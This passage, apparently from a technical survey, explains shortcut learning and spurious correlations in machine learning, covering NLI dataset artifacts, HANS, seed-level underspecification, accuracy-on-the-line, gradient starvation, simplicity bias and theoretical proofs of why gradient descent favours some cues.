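This is 50% if r is 0, about 67% if r is one half, and 100% if r is 1. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the figure unchanged and only makes it easier to detect. In SNLI, where each of the three labels should go with a word a third of the time, they measure the departure by

z = (p̂ − 1/3) / √((1/3)(2/3)/n)

where n is how often the word occurs and p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label. If a word has one label 36% of the time, z is about 1.8 after 1,000 occurrences and 18 after 100,000. With a strict correction for testing 28,000 words, the threshold is about 5. Very common words such as "for", "to" and "there" turn out to be among the strongest cues, although each only slightly shifts the odds.

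Models trained on SNLI learn these slight associations too. Gardner and colleagues gave a trained model one-word inputs. The average probability it assigned to a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words most associated with that label than for those least associated with it. One-word inputs are unnatural, so these differences may not reflect how much the words matter in whole sentences.

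Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this definition treats very different correlations alike. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" might predict a positive review. But it is much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" to mean "bad". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. On a causal view, only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious, because changing that word would not change the correct label.

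Eisenstein makes the difference precise with a small grammar that generates reviews of pizza and sushi. A parameter α, between −1 and 1, sets how strongly the food goes with the sentiment:

P(positive | pizza) = (1 + α)/2

If α is 0.6, 80% of pizza reviews are positive. Setting α to 0 removes this correlation, but "delicious" still predicts a positive review unless negation is extremely common. Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally frequent and 10% of each use a negation, as in "wasn't delicious". A review with a positive adjective is then positive 90% of the time. The adjective would carry no information only if half of the reviews used a negation. Almost no natural collection of text would meet Gardner and colleagues' condition.

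Even if no word in a dataset were informative about the label on its own, a word could still help determine the label. For example, changing "delicious" to "disappointing" would still reverse the sentiment.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that are irrelevant to the label from features that the label depends on but that don't determine it alone. A model should ignore the first kind, but it needs the second kind to do the task. In natural language inference, "not" belongs to the second kind because adding it to a hypothesis often changes the correct answer.

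This dispute comes partly from different aims. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is a useful cue for classifying reviews accurately, and object to it only as evidence of understanding. The link between "amazing" and praise is mostly sound under the practical definition of a spurious correlation, because it should hold nearly everywhere people use such a classifier. The link between negation and contradiction is unreliable because, according to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), it appears in the crowdsourced data but not in text written under more natural conditions. Eisenstein argues that deciding which links will last takes knowledge of the task. Balancing the data for every word would still require judgement, because, as *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) points out, too much balancing throws away useful information.

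### Datasets written by language models

Language models now write much of the data that once came from crowd workers, and their text contains similar patterns. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B essentially the same instructions that SNLI's workers received. They trained BERT on the hypotheses alone, and it scored 86 to 96% on the model-written datasets and 72% on the human-written one.

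Word choice revealed the label more strongly in the model-written data than in the human-written SNLI because the models repeated themselves. "Swimming in a pool" appeared more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's 133,629 training hypotheses, usually as a contradiction. A simple classifier using only ten words scored above 60% on each model's data, but on SNLI it did little better than always guessing the most common label. Some of the words that revealed the label came from the examples in the instructions, as also seems to have happened with human writers. The data came from 2023 models and was not filtered, so a more careful process might produce fewer of these clues.

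Training on data with these traces doesn't necessarily make a model worse. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, trained one copy of Llama 2 7B to write examples in the style of MultiNLI and another to classify them. About 92% of the generated examples whose hypothesis used only words from the premise were labelled entailment, compared with 90% in the original data. Further training on the generated examples did not consistently lower the classifier's HANS scores. But when Zhang and Pavlick selected examples so that complete overlap always meant entailment, accuracy on the HANS examples that break this rule fell towards zero.

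### Newer models on HANS

The weakness that HANS exposed in 2019 has shrunk in newer models but not disappeared. *UNMASK* (2026) trained the base version of BERT on MultiNLI again and got 9.5% on the lexical overlap examples where the answer is non-entailment, so the original finding holds up. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) includes results for two larger open models from 2024. The table sets them beside the average of BERT's scores in 2019:

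| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84% | 97% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.7% | 98.9% | 42.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.8% | 99.5% | 43.4% |

Both newer models still answered "entailment" on more than half of the examples where that answer was wrong. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B, a much smaller model, scored 52.3% on HANS overall. An overall score near 50% could mean that a model guesses at random or always gives the same answer.

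Results on HANS also depend on the prompt. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters did little better than chance on HANS without examples, and far better with a few examples in the prompt. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly accepted 81% of the entailed lexical overlap examples, but only 16% when it was prompted to write out its reasoning first. A model that rejects nearly everything would score very well on the non-entailment half of HANS, so interpreting either half's score requires the other.

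There appear to be no published HANS scores for the strongest models of 2026, and small models' results are a poor guide to how they would score. On a related test in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), six models scored over 95% at judging whether short logical arguments were valid, while Llama 3.2 1B scored 51.9%. A high HANS score from a new model would also need careful interpretation, because the test has been public since 2019 and its sentences may be in the training data.

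Studies of the internal workings of language models suggest one reason why word order can have too little influence. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that who did what to whom affected four models' overall representations of sentences much less than it affected human judgements, although some of the models' internal components, called attention heads, tracked it reliably. BERT may similarly have had this information in 2019 but made little use of it. Other tests had shown that it could tell subjects from objects, yet after training on MultiNLI it accepted every swap.

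## Models with equal test scores that behave differently elsewhere

BERT's scores on subject-object swaps in HANS, the test of word-overlap shortcuts, varied widely between training runs, but the differences did not show up on the ordinary test. Researchers measure such differences by training many copies of a model that differ only in the random seed, a number that fixes random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. They check that the copies score about the same on test data from the training distribution, then compare them on data from a different distribution.

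If some copies of a model trained with different random seeds pass a shifted test and others fail, the training procedure is underspecified. Agreement between copies does not show that they learned the intended rule, because they may all have learned the same shortcut. Changing the seed also produces only some of the rules that the training procedure could learn, so these experiments tend to understate the problem.

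### Fifty copies of an image classifier

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from a much bigger image collection. They tested all the copies on ImageNet pictures with heavy artificial damage and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points:

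| Test | ResNet-50 | Spread | BiT | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Chance can't explain this variation, because with 50,000 test images the spread would be at most about 0.18 points if each copy's errors were independent of one another. A copy's ImageNet score also gave little indication of how well it handled the damaged images.

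Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 16% of ImageNet pictures, on average, and to 51% of ObjectNet pictures. ObjectNet shares only 113 classes with ImageNet, and the copies disagreed on 24.5% of ImageNet pictures from those classes, so the first two figures exaggerate the contrast. The copies were also wrong on about three quarters of ObjectNet pictures, and when both are wrong they can easily choose different labels.

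### Cameras, genes and occupations

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with models intended for practical use. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' AUC varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The new camera's test set had only 287 cases, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical comparison suggested that the smaller sample did not fully explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two copies had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

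The evidence from a skin-condition classifier is weaker. Ten copies of the classifier varied more in accuracy on some skin types than overall, but sampling noise could account for most of this. The variation looked systematic for only one of the four skin types tested (p = 0.03), and one such result in four tests could easily be due to chance.

The problem also affects simple linear models. To predict eye pressure from genes, researchers often group genetic variants that nearly always occur together and keep one from each group. Which one they keep hardly affects accuracy on people like those in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors that differed in which variants they kept, and trained them on mostly British participants in a large health study. The predictors were about equally accurate on other British participants, but their accuracy varied far more on non-British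 ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

For language, they pretrained BERT five times and then trained each of the five models 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 copies did this about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and human ratings. To measure how much a copy relied on gender, the researchers gave it a sentence about someone in an occupation, such as a doctor out walking. The copy rated how similar this was to the same sentence about a woman and to the same sentence about a man. For many occupations, the researchers subtracted the rating for the man from the rating for the woman, and they correlated these differences with the actual percentage of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across copies. On a second task, which was to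 work out whom a pronoun referred to, accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

Every copy had therefore learned some association between gender and occupation, and the seed affected how strong it was. Accuracy was only weakly correlated with reliance on gender (rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08 in the two tasks), so a builder could choose a copy with a weaker association with little or no loss of accuracy, but would have to measure the association to find one.

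### One hundred copies of BERT

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* reports the same kind of experiment on natural language inference. The researchers trained 100 copies of one pretrained BERT on MultiNLI, varying only the order of the examples and the starting values of the small classifier on top. Accuracy on MultiNLI's own test examples stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on 526.

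On HANS, the copies differed greatly. These are some of the results for sentence pairs where the right answer is non-entailment, although every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise:

| Sentence type | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra noun in a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Extra noun in a relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
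| Passive premise | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The standard deviation for swaps was 17 points, whereas sampling noise on 1,000 examples would produce only about one point. Even the best copy was wrong on about a third of the swaps, so the better seeds weakened the overlap shortcut without producing the intended rule. All 100 copies failed on the passive sentences, so something they shared must have caused that failure, such as the training data or the pretrained model.

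### Separate regions of the loss surface

Later work found that these copies fall into two groups. A network's parameters can be thought of as coordinates on a map, with the loss as the height of the ground at each point. Training moves downhill until it reaches a low place. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested whether the copies had ended up in the same valley by measuring the loss along the straight line between two copies A and B:

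θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, for α from 0 to 1

No ridge separates two copies if the loss on ordinary MultiNLI examples, measured along the path between them, never rises above a straight line joining the losses at the two ends. The comparison covered the five copies that did best on the lexical overlap part of HANS and the five that did worst. Ridges were low or absent between copies in the same group and high between copies from different groups.

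Neither group had learned the intended rule. Copies in the smaller group treated sentences largely as unordered sets of words, so they tended to accept swaps. Copies in the larger group were sensitive to grammar but tended to accept any complete grammatical unit of the premise as entailed, another shortcut that HANS tests. More training is unlikely to fix this. On the related task of spotting duplicate questions, copies near the edge of a group sometimes drifted towards the other group, but those near the middle became more settled as training went on.

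Juneja and colleagues found a significant difference in the two groups' ordinary accuracy on MultiNLI, so the valleys may partly reflect small differences in quality. They also point out that repeated runs of image classifiers usually end up in a single valley, so separate valleys may not explain the ResNet-50 results.

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) found where in the network the copies differ. They joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another and measured accuracy on MultiNLI. Joining copies in the early layers hardly lowered accuracy. Joining them after about three quarters of the layers lowered it significantly if the copies were of different kinds, but still hardly at all if they were of the same kind. The copies therefore seem to build similar features at first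 and use them differently near the end. This test needed only ordinary MultiNLI examples, although they had already used HANS scores to sort the copies into groups.

### How much of the variation is sampling noise

Differences in test accuracy between seeds can also be misleading. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan then split the test set in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, so their advantage had mostly been luck with those particular test images.

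Jordan separates luck from real differences by subtraction. If εᵢ is the share of runs that get test image i wrong, and a run's errors on different images are independent, the variance due to luck on n images is

(1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For CIFAR-10 this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. The remaining variance, 0.149² − 0.145², corresponds to a real spread of only about 0.03 points.

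However, Jordan found real differences on shifted tests. Across 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the spread after removing the effect of chance was 0.034 points on ImageNet, 0.179 on ObjectNet and 0.257 on a set of sketches. Using another method, D'Amour and colleagues similarly found that their copies differed on ImageNet by about as much as random errors would produce, but by more on ObjectNet.

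In these studies, the random seed can affect scores on shifted tests even when it hardly affects scores on the ordinary test, but the size of the effect varies greatly. It was a quarter of a point on sketches, which would rarely affect anyone's choice of model, and 17 points on subject-object swaps, which could.

### Accuracy on the line

Other evidence suggests that ordinary test scores are a good guide to performance elsewhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on a same-distribution test against its accuracy on a shifted test. On many pairs of tests, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line:

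| Training data | Shifted test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | new images collected in a similar way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | same classes, drawn from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | the rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, pretrained models | cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | cameras in new places | 0.536 |

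The line is straight only after a probit transform (Φ⁻¹), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The line usually lies below the diagonal, so models lose a predictable amount of accuracy on the shifted test.

Training a model for longer or on more data moved it along the line but not off it. Networks trained on 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10 fell on the same line as those trained on all of it. For this shift, collecting more data of the same kind improved performance on the shifted test, although it would not remove a shortcut under structural conflict.

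Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple mathematical model. Two classes form round clouds of points centred on μ and −μ, with a standard deviation of σ in every direction. A linear classifier with a weight vector w of length 1 is then right with probability Φ(w·μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, and also moves the first centre a distance β in a random direction Δ and the second centre the opposite way. This gives

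Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (w·Δ)

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to w, so the last term is close to zero. All the classifiers then fall on a line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, a classifier's accuracy drops from 80% to about 72%, or from 95% to about 88%.

### Shifts that break the line

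The last term is no longer negligible when the shift is not random with respect to the classifier. Suppose Δ points along a cue that one classifier uses and another ignores. Their values of w·Δ then differ, so they can have equal scores on the original test and very different scores on the shifted one. D'Amour and colleagues analysed an extreme case with simple networks whose first layer is fixed at random values. A small shift aimed at one network roughly tripled its error but barely affected another network with the same error on unshifted data.

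Miller and colleagues found a clear exception in detecting tumours in tissue from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models with about 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. Much of this variation remained after they averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs. Artificially altering the training images reduced the variation but did not remove it.

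Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relationship, with an R² of 0.44. When the researchers used noise with the same statistical pattern as the images, R² rose to 0.93, as their mathematical model would predict. The relationship also fails for adversarial examples, because ordinary models, however accurate, have almost no resistance to them.

On the camera-trap images, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different trend from models trained from scratch, but on the satellite images both groups followed the same trend. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints may help with cameras in new positions, whereas satellites always view the ground from above.

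### Whether the line is a good test of spurious cues

Models' scores on the original test and a shifted test may fall close to a straight line because the unintended cues still work on the shifted test. In the cow-and-camel example, the background was right 95% of the time in training and shape 90%. If the background rule scores 92% on a new set of photographs and the shape rule still scores 90%, the background rule ranks first on both tests. If the backgrounds are random, the shape rule ranks first.

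When the cue no longer holds in a shifted test, structural conflict can make the line slope downwards. The network trained on coloured digits, for example, beat the greyscale one in the training conditions but did far worse on the shifted test. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that standard methods, also on coloured digits, kept high accuracy in settings where colour pointed to the usual label but did badly where it pointed to the opposite one. A benchmark with only the first kind of setting would have made those methods look robust.

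An upward line is therefore weak evidence that models avoid spurious cues, and a benchmark that produces one may be poorly suited to testing methods for removing those cues. But a line does not prove that a benchmark has this flaw, since the models might rely on the cue too little for it to matter, or all rely on it to a similar extent. If a model's users expect the same sort of shift as in the benchmark, a reliable prediction of accuracy is also useful to them whichever cues the model uses.

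### How both findings can hold

Miller and colleagues compared models that ranged from poor to excellent, while the seed experiments compared models of nearly equal quality. D'Amour and colleagues' results show both patterns. BiT beat ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on all five shifted tests in the table, as expected from the line. But among copies of either network, the ImageNet score was a poor guide to performance on the damaged images.

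Some made-up numbers show how one set of models can produce both results. Suppose that accuracy on a shifted test has a standard deviation of 10 points across many different models, and that individual models deviate from the line by about 1 point. Ignoring the change of scale,

R² = 1 − 1²/10² = 0.99

The line predicts the same shifted accuracy for all models with the same ordinary test score, so that score explains none of the differences in their shifted accuracy. Even deviations from the line of 2.4 points, the spread of ResNet-50 on pixelated images, would leave R² at about 0.94 across the full set of models.

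This reconciles the findings only if deviations from the line are small compared with the range across models. Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for shifts such as the rebuilt ImageNet test set, ordinarily trained models stay within about 1 point of the line. Jordan's spread of 0.071 points on that set is well within that limit. But on the tissue images and HANS, models with nearly the same ordinary score can differ by more than 40 points.

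## Why gradient training favours some cues over others

When several rules fit the training data equally well, the model's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Much of that bias comes from gradient descent, because each step moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Cues that reduce the loss quickly gain influence early, which leaves little error for learning other cues.

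### Two perfect cues of different sizes

In logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, this effect can be calculated exactly. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and answers +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Suppose that every example with label y has the inputs x₁ = 3y and x₂ = y. Both cues predict the label perfectly, but one is three times as large as the other. The margin is the sum multiplied by the correct label:

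m = y(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) = 3w₁ + w₂

A positive margin means that the answer is right, and a larger one means that the model is more confident. For two labels, cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). One step of gradient descent with step size η changes the weights by

η · 1/(1 + eᵐ) · (3, 1)

The fraction 1/(1 + eᵐ) is the probability the model gives to the wrong label. It is the same for both weights, so every update points along (3, 1). If the weights start at zero, they are always (3c, c) for some positive number c. The larger cue then contributes 3 × 3c = 9c to the margin and the smaller one c. A cue three times as large has nine times the influence because its size both speeds up the growth of its weight and multiplies that weight in the sum.

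The table shows what the trained model does with four inputs whose correct label is +1:

| Input | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues as in training (3, 1) | 9c + c = 10c | right |
| Smaller cue reversed (3, −1) | 9c − c = 8c | right |
| Larger cue removed (0, 1) | 0 + c = c | right |
| Larger cue reversed (−3, 1) | −9c + c = −8c | wrong |

If the larger cue is the background and the smaller one is the object's shape, this model has learned a shortcut. A model that used only shape would also have classified every training example correctly, so the data did not require the shortcut. Switching to another loss that depends only on the margin would not help, because the weights would still move along the same line and the ratio would stay at nine to one.

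### How a learned cue slows the others

The same example shows how one cue can slow the learning of another. With a step size of 1, the first step changes the weights from (0, 0) to (1.5, 0.5). The margin is then 5, and the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.7%. The second step therefore adds only 0.007 to the smaller cue's weight.

Without the larger cue, the first step would also have added 0.5 to that weight, but the margin would have been only 0.5 and the probability of the wrong label would have been 38%. The second step would have added 0.38, about 56 times as much as with both cues. The model would have needed about 150 steps to reach the margin of 5 that it reached in one step with both.

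Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They studied cues that differ in how common they are. Every example of one class contains cue A, a share r of them also contains cue B, and the other class contains neither. If a and b measure how strongly a hidden unit responds to the two cues, and z is the unit's weight in the output, then these responses grow at the rates

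a′ = r · z/(1 + e^(z(a+b))) + (1 − r) · z/(1 + e^(za))

b′ = r · z/(1 + e^(z(a+b)))

As a grows, the denominator in the second equation grows exponentially, so b almost stops growing. Suppose that 10% of the class contains cue B and that training stops once the network is 99.99% confident about examples with only cue A. Under the paper's assumptions, the network is then at most 72% confident about examples with only cue B, even though cue B never appears in the other class.

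Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested the idea on photographs by brightening pictures of dogs and darkening pictures of cats, then training a network to tell the animals apart. It was right on 100% of test pictures altered in the same way but only 43.2% of unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. Brightness controlled the network's answers, even though the animals' shapes were still visible in every training picture. The network may still have learned something about shape. Later work on retraining only a network's last layer shows that a network can learn a cue and hardly use it.

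*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) formally defines the effect. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The two-cue model meets this definition if training includes a small penalty on large weights. With a penalty of 0.005 times the sum of the squared weights, the smaller cue's final weight is about 3.4 when it is the only cue and 0.52 when the larger cue is present.

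Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens under cross-entropy when two features have different strengths and the training examples link them. Their proof covers two-label tasks and very wide networks, whose outputs change almost linearly with their parameters during training. They also tested the explanation by penalising large outputs instead of large weights, which stops the network from becoming so confident that its errors vanish. This raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% on the coloured digits, where colour is misleading at test time.

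The network trained with this penalty still learned to use colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the misleading colour, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network, whereas a network that did not use colour would have scored about 50%. The penalty therefore worked by making the network use shape as well as colour. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty using the test data, so 68.4% overstates what a builder could expect without such data.

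### How predictive and how available a cue is

The larger cue in the two-cue example was no more reliable than the smaller one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a cue. Its predictivity is how often it indicates the right label in the training data, and its availability is how readily a model can extract and use it.

To vary these separately, they generated data with an intended cue that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut cue that was right at most 90% of the time, and made the shortcut cue larger. The statistically best classifier also uses both cues, so they measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than that classifier did. A score of 0 means no excess reliance, and the maximum is 1.

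When both cues were right 90% of the time, the networks relied too heavily on the larger one. If the shortcut was large enough, they relied on it even when it was less predictive than the intended cue, and one such network scored 0.53. When the shortcut was 64 times as large and right 85% of the time, deeper networks had a stronger bias.

Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape predicted the label. The network relied more on the circle's colour as the circle covered more of the picture. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network over-relied on the circle's colour even if it was less predictive than the square's. This may help explain why image classifiers use backgrounds, which often cover more of a photograph than the object does.

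Another experiment used photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would have for the best possible classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing parts of the background or turning the background grey all improved accuracy on these pictures. These edits did not change how often the background predicted the label, so availability must have mattered as well as predictivity.

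Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear networks. Random noise in their data often made the cues disagree, so there was a single best way to combine them, which a linear network can find by giving a small cue a large weight. The bias in the two-cue example arises because its cues never disagree, so many combinations fit equally well and the sizes of the cues determine which one the network learns.

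Their proof that linear networks are unbiased does not conflict with the example either. The proof uses a measure of whether rescaling a cue changes the pattern of a network's outputs. In the linear network they analyse, rescaling multiplies every output by the same factor, so the measure is zero however unevenly the network uses the cues. They also analyse networks with ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs. Those networks are more sensitive to the cue with the larger value of aμ, where a is the cue's size and μ increases with its predictivity. A large cue can therefore outweigh a more predictive one. But the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of their measure, so we can infer the direction of the bias from the theorem but little about its size.

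### Simple cues and complex ones

A cue can also be hard to extract because its relationship to the label is complicated. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a cue's complexity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as the cue allows. The boundary needs one piece if positive values belong to one class and negative values to the other, but four if the classes alternate across five ranges of values.

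In one experiment, every cue in the data predicted the label perfectly, but one cue could separate the classes with a single cut while the other 49 needed four. Networks of several kinds relied entirely on the simple cue. Their accuracy fell to chance when that cue was scrambled across examples, and did not change when all the others were scrambled. Networks trained without the simple cue reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones, so the complex cues were learnable. Networks still favoured the simple cue when there were 249 complex ones.

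Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in images made up of a handwritten digit above a small photograph. Images in one class showed a zero and a car, and those in the other showed a one and a truck. Four well-known image networks used only the digit. Swapping the photographs did not affect their answers, although a network trained on the photographs alone classified them with 95.4% accuracy.

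This simplicity bias can lower accuracy even when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. In another experiment, the simple cue was right 95% of the time and each complex cue was always right. The networks still relied on the simple cue and scored 94 to 95% on new examples, although they could have reached 100% with any complex cue. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so they had apparently memorised many of the examples they could not classify from the simple cue. Tuning the optimiser settings did not solve the problem.

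The most accurate rule for the training distribution used the complex cues, so this is not structural conflict. Gradient descent did not find that rule. A builder who saw a score of 95% might conclude that the data were noisy.

### A proof for a shortcut that competes with a combination of cues

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows this competition through all of training. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone predicts the label, so the network must learn to combine them. The third number is a shortcut that equals the label in all but a share q of examples. The other numbers are random.

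The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Its training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each update from a small batch of examples, and each batch here is new. The proof divides training into stages:

1. In a very short opening stage, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut comes to have the same sign as the unit's weight in the output. The unit then pushes the output in the direction that the shortcut indicates.
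2. The weights on the shortcut grow exponentially. The weights on the XOR combination can also grow exponentially, but they start far behind. By the end of this stage the network's answers follow the shortcut.
3. For the rest of training, the network is confident about the examples that fit the shortcut, so they produce little error. The shortcut's growth slows, and the growth of the XOR weights is almost completely suppressed.

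The difference in the second stage comes from how the two cues relate to the label. The shortcut correlates with it directly, so its weight receives a push from the first step. A hidden unit receives a push towards the XOR combination only to the extent that its random starting weights already resemble that combination. If θ is the size of the starting weights, the growth per step is, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

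shortcut: η(|w| + θ)

XOR combination: at most η(|w| + θ/√d)

With 10,000 inputs, the starting push towards XOR is therefore about a hundred times weaker. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on those that contradict it. This holds even after about as much training as the network would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut.

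The proof requires counterexamples to be very rare. Their share q must shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows, faster than 1/log d. If q stays fixed, the shortcut's growth eventually stops, because the pull from the examples that contradict it balances the pull from those that fit it. In a simplified model with one hidden unit, this happens when the margin from the shortcut reaches

γ = ln((1 − q)/q)

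At that point the model's confidence in the shortcut equals the shortcut's accuracy. If 10% of examples contradict it, the model is 90% confident. The counterexamples still produce large errors, which make the XOR weights grow at a rate of 2q(1 − q)γ. The rate is 0.40 when 10% of examples are counterexamples, 0.09 when 1% are, and 0.014 when 0.1% are. Making counterexamples ten times rarer therefore slows the learning of the intended rule by a factor of about four to seven. This agrees with Tu and colleagues' finding that pretrained language models depend on a few counterexamples to avoid shortcuts.

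In simulations with enough counterexamples, the full network eventually learned XOR. Some hidden units then responded mainly to XOR and others mainly to the shortcut, which the network never completely unlearned.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reaches a more favourable conclusion about SGD. In its proof, updates calculated from the whole training set favour the shortcut, while updates from small batches favour the intended cue. In its experiment on coloured digits, the network learned colour quickly and came to rely on the digit's shape later, and smaller batches reduced the reliance on colour. But the proof assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two cues. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's model, the shortcut becomes dominant before the network has developed a separate part for the intended cue. The two proofs also use different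 losses, so they do not contradict each other.

### Shortcuts and the neural tangent kernel

Other theoretical work asks which patterns a network learns fastest. The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one input x′ changes a network's output on another input x:

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here ∇f(x) lists how much the output on x changes with each parameter. In an extremely wide network, the kernel stays nearly constant during training. The output then splits into fixed patterns, called eigenfunctions, which the network learns independently under squared loss. The error remaining in each pattern after time t is proportional to e^(−ηκt), where κ is that pattern's eigenvalue.

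In a linear network, two cues of sizes 3 and 1 that vary independently have eigenvalues of 9 and 1. By the time the error for the larger cue has fallen to 1% of its starting value, about 60% of the error for the smaller cue remains. With enough training both errors would vanish, so this difference in speed explains why a network learns some cues first but not why it continues to rely on them.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, address both questions for linear networks. They assume that the training examples form clusters, and that most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, a cluster with a share π of the examples and a centre at distance M from zero has the eigenvalue

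κ = V + πM²

where V is the average variance within the clusters. Patterns for larger clusters therefore have larger eigenvalues, and the network learns them sooner. Once training with squared loss has finished, the weight on each cluster's direction has the size

πM / (V + πM²)

Suppose M is 1, and one cluster has 95% of the examples and another has 5%. If V is 0.1, the weights are about 0.90 and 0.33, so the common cluster keeps much more influence after training. If V is 0.001, the weights are nearly equal, at about 0.999 and 0.98. The imbalance lasts only because the examples within each cluster vary.

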